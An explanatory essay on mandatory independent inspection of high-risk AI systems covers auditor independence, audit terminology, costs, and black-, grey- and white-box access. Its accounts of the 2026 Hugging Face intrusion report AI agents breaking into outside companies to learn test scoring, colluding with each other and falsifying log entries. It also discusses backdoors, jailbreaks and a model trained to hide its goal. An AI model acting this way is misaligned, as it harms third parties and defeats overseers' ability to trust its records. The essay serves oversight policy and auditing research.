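# Mandatory third-party access to high-risk AI systems: what it requires and who should carry it out

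## What the proposal asks for and the terms it uses

Mandatory third-party access is an AI governance proposal that would require companies to open their high-risk AI systems to inspection by independent outsiders. Companies would also have to build these systems so that inspectors can learn something from examining them.

Outside scrutiny of advanced AI now happens mostly on the companies' terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Food, consumer goods and company accounts all get stricter outside checks. Interest in closing this gap has grown quickly. *Proposals for Third-Party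 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. CDT expects outside assessors to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers. It also warns that it is still hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure.

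### Two senses of "high-risk"

A high-risk AI system is one whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people. The danger may come from what people use the system for or from what it is able to do. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, uses both ideas. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A system can be high-risk in one sense but not the other, as three cases show.

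A hiring filter that ranks job applicants is high-risk by use because people's livelihoods depend on it, even if the software is very simple. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even where a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). That seems right, because a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications has let the filter reject 480 people.

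A medical planning tool is also high-risk by use, though the risk may come from how its models are combined. In *Open Watchbot Transparency*, an unfinished essay, Michael Trestman imagines a healthcare application in which one language model writes 100 treatment plans for each patient and a second selects one for its low cost. If one plan in fifty leaves out a follow-up scan, the chance that a batch contains at least one such plan is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If leaving out the scan always makes a plan cheaper than the rest, the second model would select such a plan whenever there was one, and a fault in 2 per cent of plans would reach about 87 per cent of patients. An inspector who tested only the model that writes the plans would probably pass it.

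The last case is a frontier model that its developer uses only in-house. It has no applicants or patients, so a definition based on use covers it poorly or not at all, but its capability makes it high-risk. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, so a model that isn't improved drops out of the category as others advance. They want audits to cover internal use, which inspections of products on sale would miss, because a model that no customer touches can still lead to harm, for instance if someone steals it.

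A system can be high-risk in both senses, as when an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants. Checking the underlying model does not remove the need to check the application, and Brundage and colleagues recommend layering the two checks.

### Who counts as a third party

The first party is the company that built the system. A second party is a customer or business partner, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. The bank has more reason to look for faults that would cost it money than for faults that would hurt other people. A third party neither built the system nor uses it commercially, and does not answer to the first or second party.

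Writers on auditing draw this last boundary in different places. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for assessments by external people. The AI Now Institute, a research group, reserves it for journalists, independent researchers and others who have no contract with the organisation under audit. Most professional AI auditors would not meet that definition, because the companies they audit hire them.

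It may be more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, put control of the auditor on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the team reviews its own work
- 1: a second team under the same management does the review
- 2: a separate organisation does it, and the audited company pays
- 3: someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access

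They place most third-party algorithmic audits today at grade 2. They also grade the evidence and whether the auditor relies on AI components that the audited system shares, and the whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades. An audit by a human inspector whom a regulator appoints and pays therefore gets grade 1 if the inspector works from logs that the company could have altered. The rule is harsh, but even an honest auditor is not much use with doctored records, and the word "independent" hides that problem.

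Being outside the company is not enough either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes some third-party work as supplementation, in which outsiders lend a developer expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing. This may well make the model safer, but it does little to check the developer's claims.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and research access

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use words such as "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which leaves policymakers and companies expecting different things from the same exercise. The hiring filter helps to distinguish these terms.

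An evaluation tests what a system does or can do. A tester might send the filter 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often the scores differ. An audit is a check against a claim, a standard or a law, and ends in a stated conclusion. If the vendor claims that the filter treats men and women alike, the auditor might run the same test, read the logs, interview the engineers and then declare the claim true or false. Confidence in the conclusion should depend on what the auditor saw and what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express that confidence.

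Sources define "audit" and "evaluation" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) defines an audit as a kind of structured evaluation, while Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly enough to cover the study of whole organisations. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the safety group Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. The research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR's review of the developer Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an analysis of evidence. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ. If a law required only "an audit", it could produce test results that nobody interprets, or a careful interpretation of whatever facts the company chose to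 hand over.

Certification goes further than an audit. A recognised body declares that a product or company meets a published standard, and buyers and regulators can rely on the declaration without repeating the work. The EU's version for products is conformity assessment, in which the maker shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. Sometimes the maker carries it out alone, and sometimes an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, must do it. Certificates suit products that stay the same, but AI systems change every few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when the assumptions behind it stop holding.

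Research access differs from all of these because researchers choose their own questions and publish what they find, without having to give anyone a verdict on the system. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. It adds that the access people need depends on the question, and ranges from a system's inputs and outputs alone (black-box access) to the model's internals (white-box access).

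### Architectural transparency

The second half of the proposed duty is to give the system architectural transparency, which means building it so that outsiders can inspect its parts, records and behaviour. The closest published idea is "auditability", which *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents, systems that act by themselves through software tools. The paper treats accountability as the goal, auditing as the process, and auditability as the property of the system that makes auditing possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions while it runs and afterwards.

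A right of access is of little use without this property. Suppose a rule requires an agent to get a user's approval before it uses a certain tool. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot establish whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove that when a required field is missing from every relevant entry, compliance is undecidable, so no inspector can settle the question later, however skilled.

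Architectural transparency is different from public disclosure, though the two are easily confused. A company can publish long reports about a system without letting any outsider examine it, or publish nothing and still give a confidential inspector full access. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this second arrangement "qualified transparency", an idea she traces to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Under it, expert bodies get full access and owe a legal duty of confidentiality in return. Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" alone to mean full public disclosure, so the word's meaning depends on the source.

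Explainable AI, by contrast, is a family of techniques for making a model's decisions understandable to people, often one decision at a time. These techniques address technical opacity, the difficulty of following a very complicated calculation. Söderlund points out that trade secrecy also creates opacity, so a simple decision tree can still be a black box to everyone outside the firm. Even a true explanation can miss the problem. In the medical planning tool, each patient could receive an accurate account of why the chosen plan suits their condition without being told about the 99 discarded plans or the rule that discarded them. Someone has to inspect the application to find that rule.

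### Trestman's proposal

Trestman wrote the essay to fill this gap. It is one author's undated working draft, and Trestman acknowledges that it is incomplete in places and leaves more problems open than it settles. It deserves attention because Trestman both demands very deep access and takes an unusually firm view of the government's role.

Trestman argues that AI agents make too many decisions, too quickly, for human reviewers to follow, and wants other AI agents to monitor them. A "watchbot" is an automated auditor that checks a system against legal, ethical or technical standards. Operators would design high-risk systems to give watchbots full access, including to the application code around a model and the model's text inputs and outputs. Watchbots would be open-source, so that anyone could study, improve or run them, but the company under inspection could not design or control them.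 A watchbot working inside a company would give the operator a detailed private report and the public a redacted one. AI companies would help pay for this auditing as an ordinary cost of business.

Trestman holds that no acceptable plan may depend on the state to implement it, because such a plan would arrive too late and might have been designed to fail. Trestman moves between a narrow and a wide version of this claim. In the narrow version, governments may require inspections and punish violations, as long as they do not have to run the inspections. This is compatible with a legal mandate. In the wide version, the scheme needs no legal authority at all, because companies will opt in to earn trust and head off heavier regulation. That would make it a voluntary programme, which a company with something to hide can decline to join.

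### Three jobs, and who pays

Separating three jobs clears up much of the confusion. The mandate is the rule that requires inspection. Implementation is carrying out the inspection. Enforcement is acting on the results, for example by fining a company or taking a product off the market. Brundage and colleagues make a similar division. They argue that governments have a key role in setting standards and in enforcement, but typically do not conduct audits themselves.

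Even when a single agency handles both inspection and enforcement, it may do the first without the second. Söderlund recounts Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which in 2012 examined whether Google had manipulated search results in favour of its own services. The inquiry led to a recommendation to sue, but the agency closed the case before it reached court, and Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the recommendation. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over similar allegations in 2017.

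A further question is who pays. Existing arrangements share out the three jobs in different ways, though the inspected company tends to bear the cost:

| Arrangement | Who requires inspection | Who inspects | Who acts on the results | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of US listed companies | Federal law | Private audit firms | Securities regulator | The audited company |
| Certain medical devices in the EU | EU law | Notified bodies | National authorities | The manufacturer |
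| Major New York banks | Federal law | Federal Reserve staff placed inside the bank | The Federal Reserve | The banks, through charges that cover the cost of supervision |
| Trestman's scheme | Nobody at first, perhaps law later | Open-source watchbots | Customers and the public, perhaps regulators | AI companies, perhaps with public money |

The government does the inspecting itself only in the case of the banks. A commenter whom NTIA cites offered those inspection teams as a model for AI. The equivalent would be an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access like that of its staff. Company accounts show that the law can strictly require inspection and still leave the work to private firms. Those firms may need oversight too. Since 2002 the US has had a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards and disciplines firms that break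 them. Some proposals for AI follow this pattern. Under them, the state would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check developers against outcomes that the government sets.

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. But a company could pay for audits without choosing the auditor, for example by paying into a common fund while someone else made the choice. Industry would still bear the cost, but the company could not shop for a lenient reviewer. Trestman's draft calls for watchbots that companies fund but do not control. It does not settle who would hold the money or decide which watchbots receive it.

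## The argument for making outside inspection compulsory

The argument for a legal duty has four premises:

1. Developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own systems.
2. Published information cannot replace inspection, because much of what matters is confidential and takes an expert to read.
3. Developers who grant access voluntarily also set its terms.
4. The gain from compulsory inspection exceeds the cost.

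Premises 1 and 2 give reasons to let outsiders inspect high-risk AI systems, but they don't show that a law is needed, because some developers already give outsiders access without one. Premise 3 adds the reason to make inspection compulsory. Premise 4 matters because a law can solve a real problem and still create burdens that outweigh its benefits. There is good evidence that developers control voluntary access, but it is much harder to say whether the benefits of inspection justify its burdens.

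### Developers judging their own systems

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument about the most capable language models. They describe two ways a developer's own account can go wrong. The company may know of a danger and hide it, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years despite having data that showed their products were harmful. It may also never find the danger, sometimes because it has a reason not to look very hard.

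In the summer of 2026, two leading developers learned that their own AI systems had broken into other companies without their knowledge. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Anthropic then reviewed its records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier (Fortune, 2026).

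Both companies disclosed what they found, and neither case shows a company lying. Poor monitoring explains the delays at least as well as a conflict of interest does. But the cases weaken the most natural defence of self-assessment, that the developer knows its own system best. They also show that a duty to report incidents can work only once somebody has noticed one.

A developer can also investigate carefully and then interpret the results too favorably. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that, even allowing for expected changes, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because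 of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The conclusion may still be true, but the people who wrote the argument presumably found it convincing, and it took an outside reviewer to object.

The usual reply, that lawsuits and lost customers give developers plenty of reason to find faults themselves, holds when the customer is the one who gets hurt. The developer of a chatbot that gives a bank wrong figures will soon lose the bank's business. But the developer of a hiring filter that wrongly rejects applicants may never lose a client, because the employer pays for the filter and the applicants bear the harm. Hugging Face likewise had no part in the test that led to the attack on it. The conflict of interest is therefore worst where the people at risk are not the people who pay, as with many high-risk systems in both senses of the term.

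### Why publication is not enough

If companies judge themselves too kindly, a simpler remedy than inspection might be to make them publish more and let everyone else judge. Anyone can check a public document, whereas after a private inspection the public has to trust the inspector instead of the company.

Some of the relevant material should not be public, though. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for withholding information that malicious actors could use or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's answer is to show this material to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in defining these categories broadly, but the basic point is hard to deny, since a full account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help malicious actors.

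Even without secrecy, there may be far too much raw material for the public to read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million entries from a store of messages. Their analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing. If OpenAI had put all of the material online, hardly anyone could have afforded to analyze it.

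A company that publishes its own report also decides what goes in it. Forlini noted that OpenAI's 37-page report on the attack left out the instructions its staff had given the agents. Hugging Face's report was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. On this point at least, outside inspection revealed more than OpenAI's report did. The investigators had included the instructions in their list of questions, and they reported in general terms that the agents had clear orders to solve each task only in the intended way.

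The premise is weaker for simpler systems. The vendor of a hiring filter could publish the rates at which the filter selects men and women without revealing anything useful to competitors. Someone would still have to verify the figures, but that might take only days and require no access to anything very secret.

Trade secrets are much of the reason for inspection, because nobody would need a confidential inspector if companies could publish everything. They are also the standard objection to it, but businesses already show their secrets to outsiders who owe them confidentiality, including accountants and bank supervisors. Technical methods can also limit what information an inspector can take away. Protecting secrets is a good reason to restrict who may inspect, and it may justify delay or redaction, but it does not justify letting the company alone decide what counts as a secret.

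Auditors also have secrets to protect. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluation, argues that evaluation works only if it protects both the model's owner and the auditor, and that current methods protect the auditor particularly badly. A developer that can watch every test learns which faults the auditor is looking for, and could then fix only those.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example of voluntary access is the investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

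Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that for scrutiny to be independent, a developer must give up some control over four matters: who the outsiders are and who pays them, what they study and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. OpenAI's terms gave the company a large say in all four.

OpenAI chose the investigators by asking METR and Redwood to do the work. METR and Redwood do not accept payment for such assessments, so OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied the $400,000 of computing for free. The investigators originally planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI then invited the three investigators back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

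The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the main events were, in order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether the agents tried to conceal what they did
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour

The first six questions resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

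OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine. It chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator rights on an internal system that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came then, according to its explanation. Those dates make sense for an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had disclosed that related activity began in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, and the agreement did not let the investigators examine either.

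The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

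For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the outside inspectors about 285 records of agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it gave them 1,196 records for the last visit, selected by a simpler and broader search. They estimate that the agents in the full set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Both return visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially. OpenAI was not obliged to extend access beyond the two days first agreed. If it had refused, the public would have received a less detailed account, and in places probably a wrong one.

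In the published report, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than a hundred, and they had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also cut some figures and some details of how the internal model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not flag, and they stated that it had not.

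Even on these terms, the investigators learned a good deal. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how a test was scored, whereas many press reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers. They also found that the test had contributed to the attack, because many of its tasks had no permitted solution. Some records contained falsified entries, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed others.

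The public probably lost more from the limits on scope than from the redactions. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff who were running the test. This is the most important fact for judging whether the incident could happen again, and the outside investigators had no mandate to examine it. The account of the failure comes from OpenAI. It is fairly candid, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response, but readers have to take the account on trust.

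The investigators also write that they were aware, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but any evaluator who depends on being invited back faces the same pressure, and most will not disclose it.

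Defenders of voluntary access can fairly answer that it sometimes goes very deep. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, though no law required it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. A mandate could lose some of this goodwill, because people may speak less freely to an inspector sent by law, with a company lawyer in the room.

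Companies can also stop granting access voluntarily. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give the institute new models to test. The institute is a government body with the skilled staff to carry out inspections, but it has no power to require them, so it needed the companies' consent.

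### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The story relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

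According to these people, the companies worried that evaluators working inside a developer could carry its secrets to a rival. The parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Until at least 5 October, both developers wanted strict control over publication, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

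In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports both companies' replies. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say so when the cuts were large.

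Two anonymous sources describing a negotiation are not strong evidence of how it ended. Two days after the story, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with access like that of Anthropic's employees, and that METR would publish the results. The companies' replies are better evidence. OpenAI's description closely matches the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, where the arrangement worked tolerably. Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it can veto reports from new evaluators, and presumably it also decides when an evaluator no longer counts as new. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would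 be better.

The trade-secrets objection is harder to answer here. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may be both the developer's most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. Redaction rules can't remove that overlap, so someone has to decide case by case what to disclose, and at present the developer does.

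A law that required only "an independent audit" would not fix this, because a developer could still pick a friendly auditor, exclude awkward questions and edit the report. The law would have to take the four decisions that Anderljung and colleagues list, or at least the final say on them, away from the company. Air-accident investigators, for example, can decide which questions to ask without the airline's agreement.

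### What inspection costs

Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1 million. That may be about right for a frontier developer, given that the Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of computing, not counting wages. If one inspection in a hundred prevents a serious incident, inspections break even if the average incident prevented would have done $100 million of damage. Damage on that scale is easy to imagine from models that can break into other companies' systems. It is hard to imagine from a hiring filter that a ten-person firm sells to local employers, and a $1 million inspection would put that firm out of business.

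Anderljung and colleagues therefore want scrutiny to grow with risk. They suggest judging risk by a system's capabilities, its novelty, its field of use and the number of people it affects. They compare this to aviation, where a change to an existing aircraft design gets less scrutiny than a new design. On this approach, a small firm's hiring filter might need only a standard test and a check of its records, costing a few thousand dollars. If the filter needed more than that, the fourth premise would probably fail for most small vendors.

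Large developers can afford inspection, and their leaders now support some of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Amodei had gone further in June, arguing for mandatory testing and audits and a government power to block or reverse a release. It is reasonable to suspect that big companies like rules their smaller rivals cannot afford, which is another reason to exempt small firms from the expensive parts.

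Compulsory inspection can also delay releases. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model's release, the length of time GPT-4 had received. Developers now replace their models so quickly that a six-month wait could outlast a model's time at the frontier. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggested to Axios that outsiders should instead assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. Because these inspections would not be tied to release dates, they would cause less delay, and they would also cover models that a company never releases.

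Security is the more serious worry. Every additional person with access is another way for a model to leak, and nobody can recall a stolen model. Anderljung and colleagues raise this problem themselves and favour controlled access through cloud interfaces, which let inspectors study the model without taking a copy. Outsiders can also cause accidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's incidents all arose in tests that one outside partner had built, with an internet connection that should not have been there.

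That example is stronger evidence against careless testing than against inspection. The company had chosen the partner, and the partner was running dangerous tests, while many inspectors would only read records and interview staff. But it does mean that a law forcing companies to admit inspectors must also impose security rules on the inspectors, which will add to the cost. The fourth premise looks plausible for frontier developers and for widely used systems that make important decisions about people. For other developers and systems, it depends on whether inspection can be done cheaply.

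### Immature methods and false reassurance

This argument assumes that inspectors can find what they are looking for. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that there are many questions about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Standard tests go out of date as models improve, and Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers were still developing tests for some of the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons.

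The Hugging Face investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help. Its three investigators could not read all the material in that time, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Instances of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators caught errors in them, some only after a while. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an audit scores lower when the auditor relies on AI components that the audited system shares, so this investigation would be marked down heavily.

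Immature testing methods are a good reason not to make a product's release depend on a single score, but a weaker reason to keep inspectors out. An inspector can check whether a company's records support its claims even without a settled science of measuring danger. Developing better methods also depends on access. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that outside inspectors may have more in common with scientists than with auditors, and want standards to specify which dangers to look for but not which tests to use.

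Weak audits do the most damage when people believe the results, and can then be worse than no audits. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems have a dangerous fault, and that audits catch 6 of the 10, which the developers then repair. If nobody changes their behaviour, the audits prevent 60 per cent of the harm. But if a pass leads people to use the systems three times as much, the four remaining faulty systems will do as much harm as twelve would have done before, which is more than the original ten. In general, audits that catch a share *d* of the faults increase the total harm if they make people use the systems more than 1/(1 − *d*) times as much. That threshold is 2.5 times for audits that catch 60 per cent of faults, and ten times for audits that catch 90 per cent. This calculation leaves out the benefits of wider use.

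Making outside inspection compulsory guarantees that it takes place, but does not by itself make it good. Anderljung and colleagues cite the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditors failed to report years of fraud because they depended on the management, had reasons not to criticise it, and used formulaic standards. The law required those audits because Enron was a listed company. Anderljung and colleagues also cite Volkswagen, which built cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Those tests were compulsory too.

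They propose using several competing teams and rewarding those that expose flaws, so that an auditor gains more from finding a fault than from missing it. The form of the report also matters, because a certificate encourages people to stop thinking. Wijk and colleagues state what they could not examine, which records were incomplete and how far they relied on an unreliable assistant, so nobody could reasonably take their report as proof of safety. A law could require every inspection report to include the same information, and forbid companies to advertise the result as proof of safety.

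## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor who can only type questions into a system may miss a fault that they would find in minutes by reading its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more access. When it was published, outside auditors of the leading models could, as far as the public knew, send inputs, read outputs and see little else. Casper and colleagues warned that this limited access could become the legal standard, which companies had already lobbied for. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than looking at its source code.

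Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. These don't form a single scale from least to most access, since an auditor could have every document about a model and still be unable to query it.

### What each kind of access shows and hides

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. This is enough to run the paired-application test on the hiring filter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access. Outputs show how the system behaves, the auditor can try situations that have not yet come up, and the method works on any kind of system.

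Black-box testing is much worse at showing that a fault is absent than that one is present. Suppose a system fails on one input in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 random tests find no failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so an auditor who gets that result can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But if people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Someone who plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off) will pick a phrase that no tester is likely to try. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards).

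With black-box access, an auditor also can't see which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters because a model that relied on the filter could give the dangerous answer if the filter failed.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs. If a hiring filter accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, and equally qualified men score 0.9 and women 0.51, a black-box auditor who sees only the decisions will find no difference between them. An auditor who also sees the scores can tell that a slightly higher threshold would reject the women. Probabilities also help auditors measure how often rare outputs occur. If a language model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, measuring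 that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of tries. An auditor who can see the probabilities and knows what the answer looks like can calculate the rate directly.

Researchers define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes permission to fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data, which means training it further on a few new examples, while Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Safety training often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring it back. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune can therefore find out which dangerous abilities a thief could restore in a stolen model. If a law required "grey-box access", developers and auditors would argue about whether that covered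 fine-tuning, so it would be better for the law to list the operations the auditor may perform.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in one value would alter the output. An auditor looking for an input that breaks the model can use the gradients to guide the search instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the best attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed one.

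Activations can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect examples of its answers to conservatives and liberals and compare them. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If a good classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. If the classifier succeeds, that doesn't show that the model panders, because a model may represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

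White-box access to a model doesn't reveal anything outside the model. In Trestman's medical planning tool, an auditor could study the weights of both models without learning that the application requests 100 plans or prompts the second model to favour low cost, because those instructions are in the application's code.

An auditor needs outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation, details of how people use the system and the results of the company's own tests. Training data can both reveal faults and explain them. For example, a hiring filter may favor men because most of the past employees in its data were men. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets after earlier checks had missed it. Internal test results save the auditor from repeating work and show what the company knew when it released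 the product. But documents describe what the company believes, or wants others to believe, about a system, so the auditor still has to query the system to check them.

Documents are also hard to use without someone to explain them. In September 2026, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, gave an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

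Auditors also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. White-box access is of little use if it ends before evaluators get their tools working.

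### Whether deeper access finds more

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API, an interface for sending it inputs from another program.

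This is good evidence that access matters, but only one team worked without it, and a different team might have done better. The game also does not show which kind of access helped, because the successful teams had both the weights (white-box access) and the training data (outside-the-box access).

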